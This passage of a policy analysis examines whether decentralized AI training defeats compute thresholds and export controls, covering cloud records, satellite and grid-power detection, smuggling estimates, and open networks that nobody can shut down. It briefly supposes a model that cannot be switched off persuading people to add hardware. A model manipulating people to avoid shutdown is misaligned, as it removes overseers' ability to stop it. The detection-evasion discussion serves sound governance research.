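| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

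AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the largest gain amounts to less than one question. The run was also supposed to teach the model to keep its reasoning to a length chosen by the user, but it was too short to do so. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning, which they say left little room for improvement. That is plausible, but it means that while INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the system works, it is very weak evidence that such a system can produce a much more capable model.

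For its next model, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used 512 H200s, linked by very fast connections, for two months. It started from GLM-4.5-Air, a freely available model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. The finished model scored 88.0 on AIME 2025 and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 82.0 and 61.5 for Z.ai's own finished version.

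A few details of the run suggest why a single cluster was attractive. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on worked examples across all 512 chips, and this kind of ordinary training needs fast links. During reinforcement learning, it sent updated models to machines that were still working on their attempts. Without this, each step took more than twice as long. A model of 106 billion parameters is about 212 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. At INTELLECT-2's download speed, sending it out would take 48 minutes, while a whole training step took 25, so scattered machines would always have been at least two versions behind. The software could handle that delay, since it accepted attempts up to eight versions old, but a company that could rent 512 chips in one place had little to gain from using scattered machines.

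The choice is relevant to step 2 because a startup whose founders want to decentralize AI could get the hardware it needed from the ordinary rental market. Even if every chip had been busy for the full two months, the work would have come to about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. Most of the saving in compute came from starting with a model that Z.ai had already pretrained.

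### Cheaper training and scattered training

People often conflate two claims about why thresholds are weakening: that capable models need less compute, and that developers can spread out the compute they use. INTELLECT-3 and most of the 2026 Claude models support the first claim but are irrelevant to the second. Ball makes both claims in the same essay but distinguishes them.

If the first claim is right, the second matters less. With a sixfold fall each year in the compute needed, a capability that now takes 100 days on 29,000 H100s would take the same time on about 4,800 after one year, 800 after two and 135 after three. Those 135 chips would fit in one room and cost about $650,000 to rent for the 100 days. A developer who wanted to avoid a threshold would have no reason to recruit thousands of strangers over the internet, because the run would already be far below the threshold.

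Scattered compute and more efficient training also call for different remedies. Lawmakers can deal with scattering by adding up a developer's compute across all its sites, but this doesn't help if a model needs less compute in total. For that they can lower the threshold, which brings it closer to what open networks can reach. The law would then apply sooner to runs with many contributors and perhaps nobody in charge, and a regulator would have to find those runs before it could enforce the law.

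## Whether scattered training can be detected or stopped

Step 3 of the futility argument is that governments can neither detect scattered training nor stop it. How true this is depends on who is training. A large company using several of its own sites has little chance of hiding them, while a developer who wants to avoid the rules has a strong reason to hide its training. An open network has to advertise for contributors, but it may have nobody in charge whom a government could order to stop.

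### A large company using its own sites

Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2025 that governments could still keep track of large companies. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they expect distributed training to produce more data centers but hardly any more owners. Only about a dozen companies own enough hardware for a frontier run, even if each one combines all its sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much hardware each customer uses and how much data it moves, and they could share those records. Linking distant sites may also require new fiber-optic cable, and the long trenches for it would be hard to hide.

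Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated while low-communication training methods have spread. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners held 63 percent of the world's total in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI has also worked out what a very large distributed run would involve. In its model, one company uses 10 gigawatts of hardware at 23 sites between Illinois and Georgia, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A ring of fiber 4,800 kilometers long connects them. The company trains a model with 72 trillion parameters by ordinary data parallelism, so the sites have to exchange complete gradients after every batch, about once every five seconds. Epoch AI gives each link a capacity of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, 30 times that of a major transatlantic cable. At 16 bits per number, sending the gradients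 takes

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits per second) ≈ 0.19 seconds.

The signal takes about another 0.02 seconds to travel around the ring. The whole exchange therefore adds less than 5 percent to each step, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, which is little compared with the $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

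Such a company would be very easy to find. Even its smallest site would use as much electricity as a large factory, and it would need permits and power contracts in 23 places instead of one. Epoch AI reports that utilities take more than 55 months to process a request to connect a load above 200 megawatts. Companies spread out their training because they are short of power, and to get it they have to tell many people what they are building.

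The fiber is probably the least reliable clue. Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States already has large amounts of unused underground cable, known as dark fiber. Epoch AI also deliberately modeled the most demanding training method, and low-communication training needs far less capacity. A company might therefore connect its sites without laying new cable, although it would still have to buy the chips and electricity.

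The figure of a dozen companies also applies only to the largest runs. It would take 29,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, which is a tiny share of the world's stock, and many more than a dozen companies could afford that many. Most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a regulator who watches only the dozen biggest owners could miss a company training a very capable model.

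Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal what the chips are computing, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check the figures. A company could understate its total, but it could do that just as easily with a single data center, so distributed training did not create this weakness in the reporting rules.

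Stopping the run would be fairly simple, because one company coordinates all the sites. A court can order its managers to halt the whole run, and the company has employees, bank accounts and considerable property to lose if they refuse.

### A developer who wants to stay hidden

Dean Ball's example of a run divided among several data centers is one form of compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation, including disguising a run as something else. Using several sites because of a power shortage would not count, since the developer isn't trying to avoid regulation.

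*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Heim co-wrote, calls detecting a scattered training run "relatively straightforward" when all the parts run on one provider's hardware, because that provider has all the records. Detection is much harder when the parts run on several providers' hardware and the providers don't share records. The paper estimates that a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under the limit for each customer, and that finding that many with enough hardware would be difficult. That number depends on where lawmakers set the limit, and it would fall if capable models kept needing less compute.

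Seferis and Fist propose a way for providers to combine what they know:

1. Each provider verifies its customers' identities and records the total operations, speed and data traffic of large jobs.
2. Software flags any job that might be training, using a limit well below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest 10^24.
3. The software adds up a customer's flagged jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data.
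4. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, a person investigates.

One argument for detection is that a developer can add misleading activity to a computing job but cannot remove the computation that training requires. A detection system can also tolerate false alarms, because few customers rent hardware on this scale and an unnecessary inquiry does little harm.

This design rests on reasoning and has not been tested against people trying to defeat it. Existing software can identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but researchers have not systematically tested the software on jobs disguised as something else. The design also requires competing companies, perhaps in several countries, to share records about their customers. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks and monitoring was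 moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if parallel jobs exchanged almost no data. They thought this was a long way off, partly because a frontier run would still be easy to spot after a thousandfold cut in traffic. The Covenant run has since cut its traffic about 4,400-fold, though for a much smaller model. Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem, because machines can generate attempts without communicating with each other. Transformer's article raises the same caveat about Heim and Pilz's argument and quotes the researcher Ege Erdil, who calls this kind of training "something we don't understand as well".

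Cloud records don't help if the developer owns the hardware, because inspectors would then have to find the buildings. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data center inspectors could detect. Satellites can usually identify a site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, by its large cooling equipment. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, data centers look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that inspectors cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if somebody is actively hiding it.

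Purchase records are more complete than satellite surveys, but they have gaps too. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Many of those chips probably belong to small firms doing nothing unusual. Still, a million is about 35 times the number needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations, so the number of untraced chips would not rule out a secret run.

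*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that a developer could exceed compute thresholds on unregistered hardware, but at a cost that rises steeply with scale. MIRI, which favors an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, says in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that such a network would probably be discovered, because people have to install and repair the machines at every site and any of them could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise predicts that extremely scattered networks would involve "many accomplices".

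Every site also needs electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's proposed treaty would leave unregistered, draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. They draw it day and night, whereas most businesses use far less when they are closed. Only 0.8 percent of a sample of large buildings had a load nearly as constant as that of a training site.

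Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that some 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The province's electricity company, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of the network with the power recorded by customers' meters. It reduced the theft by more than 80 percent. This is encouraging, but the same method would not expose an AI developer who pays for its electricity, because its meter would record the power it used. The electricity company would instead have to notice a suspicious customer, or find hardware hidden among a larger customer's equipment.

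In that situation, the number of sites works against the developer. If inspectors visit a randomly chosen share *f* of all the buildings that might contain hidden hardware, and the developer uses *k* of them, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. If a run uses 100 hidden sites, inspecting 3 percent of the buildings gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it uses ten, inspectors would have to visit 26 percent for the same chance. Parshall estimates that finding a run of 10^26 operations within two years would take fewer than 8,000 inspections a year, even on unfavorable assumptions. A run of 10^25 could take about 40,000 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections that the US workplace-safety agency carries out annually.

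These estimates depend on a monitoring system that does not exist. Parshall assumes that a treaty is in force, the electricity data are trustworthy and nobody generates power off the grid, and does not address whether courts would allow such monitoring. The main estimates also assume that inspectors who visit the right building always find the hardware.

Detection does not have to be certain to discourage people, however. Parshall uses a simple rule from the study of arms control, in which a developer who cares only about the expected result cheats if

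chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

A 50 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is as large as the gain. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance of being caught has to be 90 percent. A developer who expects a powerful model to bring enormous wealth or military advantage may be very hard to deter with an ordinary fine.

So governments might be able to detect a secret run, especially a large one. But a secret run somewhat above the EU's threshold might well go unnoticed today unless an insider reported it, because the shared cloud records and systematic searches are still only proposals. If a government did find the run, it could prosecute the developer and order them to shut it down, since they would still control the whole operation. However, finding one site would not automatically reveal the rest.

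### An open network that recruits strangers

Open networks are much easier to detect because their organizers have to persuade strangers to join. They therefore publicize their runs, as Prime Intellect did with its live dashboard. The Covenant run was open to anyone with suitable hardware, so a government official could have joined and received a complete copy of the model during training. Outsiders can also estimate the run's total compute from what the organizers published.

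A network open only to trusted people would be harder to observe, but it would have far fewer potential members. That makes step 3 hard to combine with step 2, which requires gathering a lot of hardware.

Whether a government could stop an open run depends on how much control its organizers have kept. Kryś and colleagues call a run *algorithmically centralized* if a single server synchronizes all the copies of the model, and *operationally centralized* if some organization assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages the resources. A government could intervene against either the server or the organization. In a true peer-to-peer network, the participants' machines would synchronize the copies and manage the run among themselves, check one another's work, and replace any machine that failed.

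Even people inside these networks disagree about how decentralized they are. In April 2026, Covenant AI left the Bittensor network, on which it had trained Covenant-72B. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of still controlling a network that supposedly had no owner. Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled all three people who jointly approve the network's upgrades, and that he had cut off payments to Covenant's part of the network. Steeves denied having the power to cut off those payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

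A government could try to stop a run on Bittensor by putting pressure on one man if Dare is right, but it would need another target if Steeves is. Steeves also predicted that Covenant AI's departure would lead to the first parts of Bittensor that run "headless", without an organizer. Cutler (2026), in *IN BRIEF*, reports that Astrid Intelligence, a company with a financial interest in the network, took the network's continued operation as proof that no single participant could disrupt it. But keeping a payment network running is much easier than training a large model. The part of Bittensor that Covenant AI left has not trained a larger model since, so pressure on the organizers might have stopped the Covenant run even if it left the network intact.

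Long's "No-Off Problem" would arise once such organizers were no longer needed. Nobody could then shut down the model alone, because the network would keep copies of each piece of it on several machines.

Some simple arithmetic shows how hard such a network could be to break. Suppose a network divides a model into seven stages, as Pluralis-8B did, and ten machines hold each stage. If a government shut down half of the machines at random, the chance that every stage survived somewhere would be

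(1 − 0.5^10)^7 ≈ 99 percent.

Shutting down 90 percent of the machines would lower the chance to about 5 percent, provided nobody joined to replace them. Training would slow down long before that, because the remaining machines would have to do all the work. A government could therefore delay a run but not end it. If the machines were spread across several countries, it would also need help from other governments.

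The participants would also lose income by switching off their machines. Long points out that a shutdown would require enough of them to leave at about the same time, and that newcomers would have to decline to take their places. A model that could influence people might even persuade them to add hardware.

Long's emergency measure is for outsiders to join the network and deliberately contribute bad results. This could work if the network checks only a sample of its members' work and punishes cheats by taking a deposit, because a government might be willing to lose a lot of deposits. If checking became nearly perfect and took little compute, Long thinks the only remaining option might be to disrupt the physical communications infrastructure. Open networks need good checks against ordinary fraud, so the progress that makes them practical would also protect them from this sabotage.

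Kryś and colleagues explain why this would be a bigger change than the release of another open model. Anyone can copy an open model such as Covenant-72B, and no government can take back all the copies. But running a powerful model for many users still requires expensive hardware, usually in large data centers, where governments can intervene. A peer-to-peer network that both trained and ran models might leave governments no obvious place to do so. Work on running models this way has already begun.

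Long replies that public training methods and shared control would still lower the overall risk. Anyone trying to build in harmful behavior secretly would find it harder. Changes to the model would need the agreement of many participants, and nobody could take a private copy and remove its safeguards. Companies and countries would also have less reason to race each other if they could share in a better model than any of them could build alone.

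Some of these arguments are persuasive, since public training methods would help outsiders look for problems and shared ownership could prevent a single company from gaining too much power. But the argument about racing assumes that networks can gather more compute than the leading companies, which they are nowhere near doing. And none of these benefits gives anyone a way to turn the model off. People might keep running a model for the money even if everyone could see it was dangerous. Preventing private copies could make matters worse, since the model would then exist only inside a network that nobody could shut down.

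## Export controls when chips need not sit together

Step 4 of the futility argument is that compute rules work only if large training runs are few, visible and stoppable. This is least true of export controls. A compute threshold applies to a particular run, so a regulator has to learn that the run exists. An export control applies earlier, when the chip is shipped. An exporter needs a license to ship an advanced chip to a restricted country, and if the government refuses, that chip can't be used for training there, whether the training happens in one data center or across many small sites.

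Export controls require officials to know where chips go after they leave the factory. Officials often don't know, but that would be just as much of a problem if every buyer trained in a single building.

Export controls restrict countries and do nothing about open networks as such. A network whose contributors bought their hardware legally in America and Europe breaks no export control, and if it publishes the finished model, Chinese developers can download it like anyone else. Decentralized training could, however, change how much a country short of chips can do with the ones it has.

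### How the American controls developed

The earliest American controls covered chip-making equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced chips, but only those that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which it could legally sell to China.

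Low-communication training threatens this limit on link speed more than any other part of the controls, because the limit rested on the assumption that slow links would rule out large runs. But the limit had already failed for simpler reasons. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that manufacturers could understate a chip's link speed, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could change later. The drafters also underestimated how far a developer could get by using many weaker chips, which CSIS calls "radically inefficient, perhaps, but an effective workaround". A year later, BIS stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes, and the H800 came under the ban. Progress in low-communication training since then has therefore not weakened the main test, which is based on how fast a chip calculates.

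In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the press had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile HBM.

The most ambitious measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published a week before it left office in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban. The rest could buy chips subject to caps and security conditions. The largest American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their installed computing power in the United States. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of closed frontier models.

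Spreading a training run across many sites would have done little to get around the caps, because a thousand small sites would use up as much of a country's allowance as one big site with the same chips. But chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy toward China then changed several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that requirement in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In 2026 the United States licensed sales of the more powerful H200. Tom's Hardware reported that spring that Nvidia had not shipped any, because the two governments had made contradictory demands. American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China,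 while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore legally train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

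A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that path. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or a few other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

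The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s.

A company that rented 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. If it rented that many from each of almost 40 operators and combined them, it could finish in about 100 days, plus any time lost to inefficiency. The rule's drafters anticipated part of this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. This is much better drafted than the Senate bill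 that counted only machines in the same place.

It is less clear whether data centers with 40 unrelated owners count as "linked" when a customer's software sends an update between them every 20 minutes. Each exporter also needs a license only if it knows about the prohibited use. Step 4 therefore fits this new rule better than it fits the older ones. A limit on rented computing power works only if somebody can add up what one customer rents from different suppliers, and low-communication training makes it easier for that customer to divide its work among them.

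### How many chips China has

For now, smuggling is a better-documented weakness in export controls than decentralized training. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the flow in two ways. The first starts with known cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, about 300,000 H100-equivalents in all, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling went unnoticed.

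Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and used evidence like this to estimate the total for 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
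| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

If the 660,000 estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. They could support more than 20 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. So the controls have not kept China below the American compute threshold. Defenders of the controls have to argue instead that they keep China's total computing power well below America's.

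Export controls look more successful when measured by each country's total computing power. Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Applying those shares to the world's stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026 gives about 14.5 million for the United States and 2 million for China. Export controls are only part of the reason for the difference, because American companies also have far more money to spend on chips.

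China is trying to replace restricted chips with its own. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recommends taking such predictions seriously.

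Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce chips equivalent to only 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China could supply that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

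### What scattering costs a country short of chips

Low-communication training doesn't give anyone more chips, and it uses the ones they have less efficiently. By Epoch AI's rough rule, a run spread over eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much compute as a run at a single site, and one spread over 10,000 sites needs six times as much. The table applies this rule to a run that must finish in 100 days and would take 5 × 10^26 operations at a single site, about as many as Grok 4's.

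| Arrangement | H100s needed | Share of China's stock | Share of the American stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 145,000 | 7% | 1% |
| Eight sites | 217,000 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 small sites | 870,000 | 43% | 6% |

An American developer who scattered the run over 10,000 sites would waste a lot of money, but a Chinese developer who did the same would also tie up almost half of the country's AI chips for more than three months. Other companies need those chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the loss of efficiency is much harder for China to absorb, and tighter controls would make it harder still.

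The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark results can roughly convert America's sevenfold advantage into time. If both countries had equally good methods and put the same share of their chips into their largest run, the advantage would be worth 0.168 × ln 7.2 ≈ 0.33 points on the formula's capability scale. Frontier models gain about 0.55 points a year, so China would be about seven months behind. Ho and colleagues' lower and higher estimates of how much models gain from extra compute give a range of four to nine months. If China alone had to spread its run over eight sites, it would fall another month and a half behind. Spreading the run over 10,000 sites would instead add more than six months.

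These delays are modest, which fits CSIS's judgment that export controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. They also depend on China having to scatter its training while the United States does not. China has several large data centers, so a training run across thousands of small sites would be a last resort.

### What low-communication training offers in return

The comparison with a single site is unfair to the sceptics in one respect, because a developer who cannot get 145,000 chips into one place has to choose between a scattered run and a smaller one. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, so it would take about 180 days to complete the run in the table. By Epoch AI's rule, two sites of that size would do about 1.75 times the useful work of one and could finish in a little over 100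 days.

By the same reasoning, decentralized training could cut the gap between China's largest training run and America's by about half at most. In early November Epoch AI put Horinger's computing power at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, but China's total computing power is about a seventh of America's. If each country could combine all its sites with no loss, and one developer could use them all, the gap would shrink from about 14-fold to about 7-fold. It would shrink no further, because American companies can use the same methods. A country's total number of chips, which export controls limit, would then matter more than it does now.

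Pooling would also make smuggled chips more useful. Sellers in China told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and lots of that size are too small for a frontier run unless somebody combines them. But the largest alleged operations don't need pooling, because a buyer who can get tens of thousands of smuggled chips can put them in a data center. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. That figure may overstate how much smuggled computing power stays in large lots. Brokers may have split up some of these shipments before they reached their final owners, and large cases are more likely to attract prosecutors and journalists.

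Older and weaker chips could become more valuable too, including some that the controls don't cover. *ETH* (2026) tests software that trains one model on a mix of chips, such as three versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B, or Nvidia's A100 data-center chips together with RTX 3090 gaming cards. The machines were in ordinary clusters with 100-gigabit-per-second links, so this is evidence that developers can mix chips in one place. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a method for mixing them across distant sites. A well-connected data center holds a complete copy of the model and trains it normally, while a group of weaker machines splits another copy among its members and compresses the data sent between them. The copies then synchronize through SparseLoCo, the method used to train Covenant-72B.

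However, a developer would need a huge number of weak chips. If each gaming card ran at a tenth of an H100's useful speed, 10^26 operations in 100 days would take 290,000 cards, before counting any efficiency lost by spreading them across sites.

Export controls also give Chinese developers a strong motive to improve decentralized training. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found in 2023 that Chinese authorities were already trying to organize the country's scarce computing resources more efficiently for training, partly because of the controls. A year later the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said that China had trained a model across several data centers with different types of chip. He had learned this in a conversation, according to Tom's Hardware's *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model*, so it is weak evidence. Any improvement that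 Chinese researchers publish would also help open networks elsewhere.

Kryś and colleagues considered most of these developments and still expected export controls to remain relevant "at least in the foreseeable future". They suggested the controls might also cover networking equipment inside servers, and the speed and delay of a chip's memory.

Limiting memory is the stronger suggestion. A chip needs fast memory however far it is from other chips, and the supply of HBM already limits Huawei's production. Limiting networking inside a server also makes sense in principle, because most low-communication methods still rely on fast links within each site. But the United States limited the links between chips in 2022, and manufacturers got around the rule within a year. Methods that split a model across home computers also show that developers can partly compensate for slow links with compression.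 A limit on networking would therefore be useful only alongside the existing limits on arithmetic speed.

### Why DeepSeek is a different dispute

DeepSeek, a Chinese company often cited as proof that export controls have failed, used its own cluster, so its success is not evidence about decentralized training. Its R1 model, built on DeepSeek-V3, appeared a week after the AI Diffusion Rule and reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost.

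In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen of CSIS saw some merit in commentators' claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed that export controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI. He rejected their other claim about DeepSeek, that high-performance AI does not require huge numbers of advanced chips.

The training figures help explain both judgments. Training V3 took 2,788,000 H800-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at two dollars an hour. The H800 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so the usual conversion from chip-hours gives about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold. A very good model had cost far less than many people in Washington expected. But DeepSeek trained it on the chip that Nvidia had designed to get around the 2022 rule. The case shows that the first version of the controls was badly drafted, but it is much weaker evidence about the version that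 replaced it.

The figure also covers only V3's training. Developers need many more chips for experiments and for serving customers. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek described its limited access to chips as a significant obstacle. Rhodium also expects frontier developers elsewhere to adopt DeepSeek's methods without cutting their compute budgets, which would still leave China at a disadvantage.

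Chinese companies still go to great lengths to get restricted chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the American government said in 2026 that Moonshot AI had bought Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which the United States bars Chinese firms from buying, and had rented foreign cloud computing to help train its models. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price or more. Few companies would pay that if efficient methods or a pool of older chips were an adequate substitute.

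## Whether a rule that can be avoided is pointless

Step 5 of the futility argument is its conclusion, that compute rules are pointless. This seems to follow if developers outside the regulated companies can gather enough hardware, train a large model on it over ordinary connections, and escape notice, and if compute rules work only when large runs are few, visible and stoppable (step 4).

Step 5 follows from step 4 only if "work" means the same thing in both. If a rule works only when nobody can avoid it, step 4 is plainly right, but a rule that fails that test may still do a lot of good. Taxes, for example, raise money even though some people evade them. If a rule works whenever it does any good at all, step 5 does follow, but step 4 is then a much bolder claim. Critics would have to show that a rule some developers avoid has no useful effect on the rest.

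### No effect or the wrong effect

In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) described three stock objections that opponents had raised against civil rights, wider voting rights and the welfare state. The *futility* objection is that a reform will change nothing important. The *perversity* objection is that it will produce the opposite of what the reformers want. The *jeopardy* objection is that it will endanger something valuable people already have. Verdon's complaint that compute rules would concentrate power is mostly a jeopardy objection.

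Hirschman noted that it is hard to argue both that a reform will have no effect and that it will backfire, so the two objections usually come from different critics. Critics of compute rules often make both. In one essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argued that developers could escape customer checks by splitting up their runs, and that governments trying to control AI would end up with less control over it. Mueller wrote that proposals to govern AI tend to be infeasible, to centralize power in ways that could backfire on their supporters, or both. Weisser called compute regulation "extremely naive" and "extremely dangerous" in the same interview.

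The objection that a rule is easy to avoid and the objection that it drives developers to move abroad or hide their work predict different behavior. Developers have little reason to move or hide unless the rule is a burden to obey and takes some effort to escape. So evidence for one objection is often evidence against the other. If a company moved its training abroad because of a threshold, for example, the threshold would have had an effect, though a bad one.

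A critic can still hold both views consistently if they apply to different people, such as law-abiding companies and everyone else, or to different results. For example, a rule might fail to stop anyone from building a dangerous model and also leave governments less aware of who is building one.

There is more reason to repeal a rule that backfires than one that does nothing. The political theorist John Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, pointed out that people have much less reason to avoid an action with no important consequences than one with bad consequences. If compute rules did nothing, the only loss would be what it costs to comply with them and run them.

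Applying one of Hirschman's labels to an objection doesn't refute it. Dunn thought that such objections could sometimes be urgent warnings. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) similarly says that evidence sometimes supports them but that they are often speculation. Ball's essay leans toward speculation here, since Ball asks readers to imagine a developer who hides a training run and doesn't name one who has.

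### What a threshold is for

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defense of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it is only loosely related to a model's abilities, which are only loosely related to the harm the model can do.

They argue that a crude measure should trigger only fairly cheap and provisional duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. What else the developer has to do should then depend on the test results, which are a better but more expensive guide to risk. They would not apply a threshold to problems like discrimination or copyright infringement, which small models can cause too.

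Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform with 40 million users can do harm too, but regulators cannot examine every website as closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047 and questioned whether cost and compute were the right basis for regulation.

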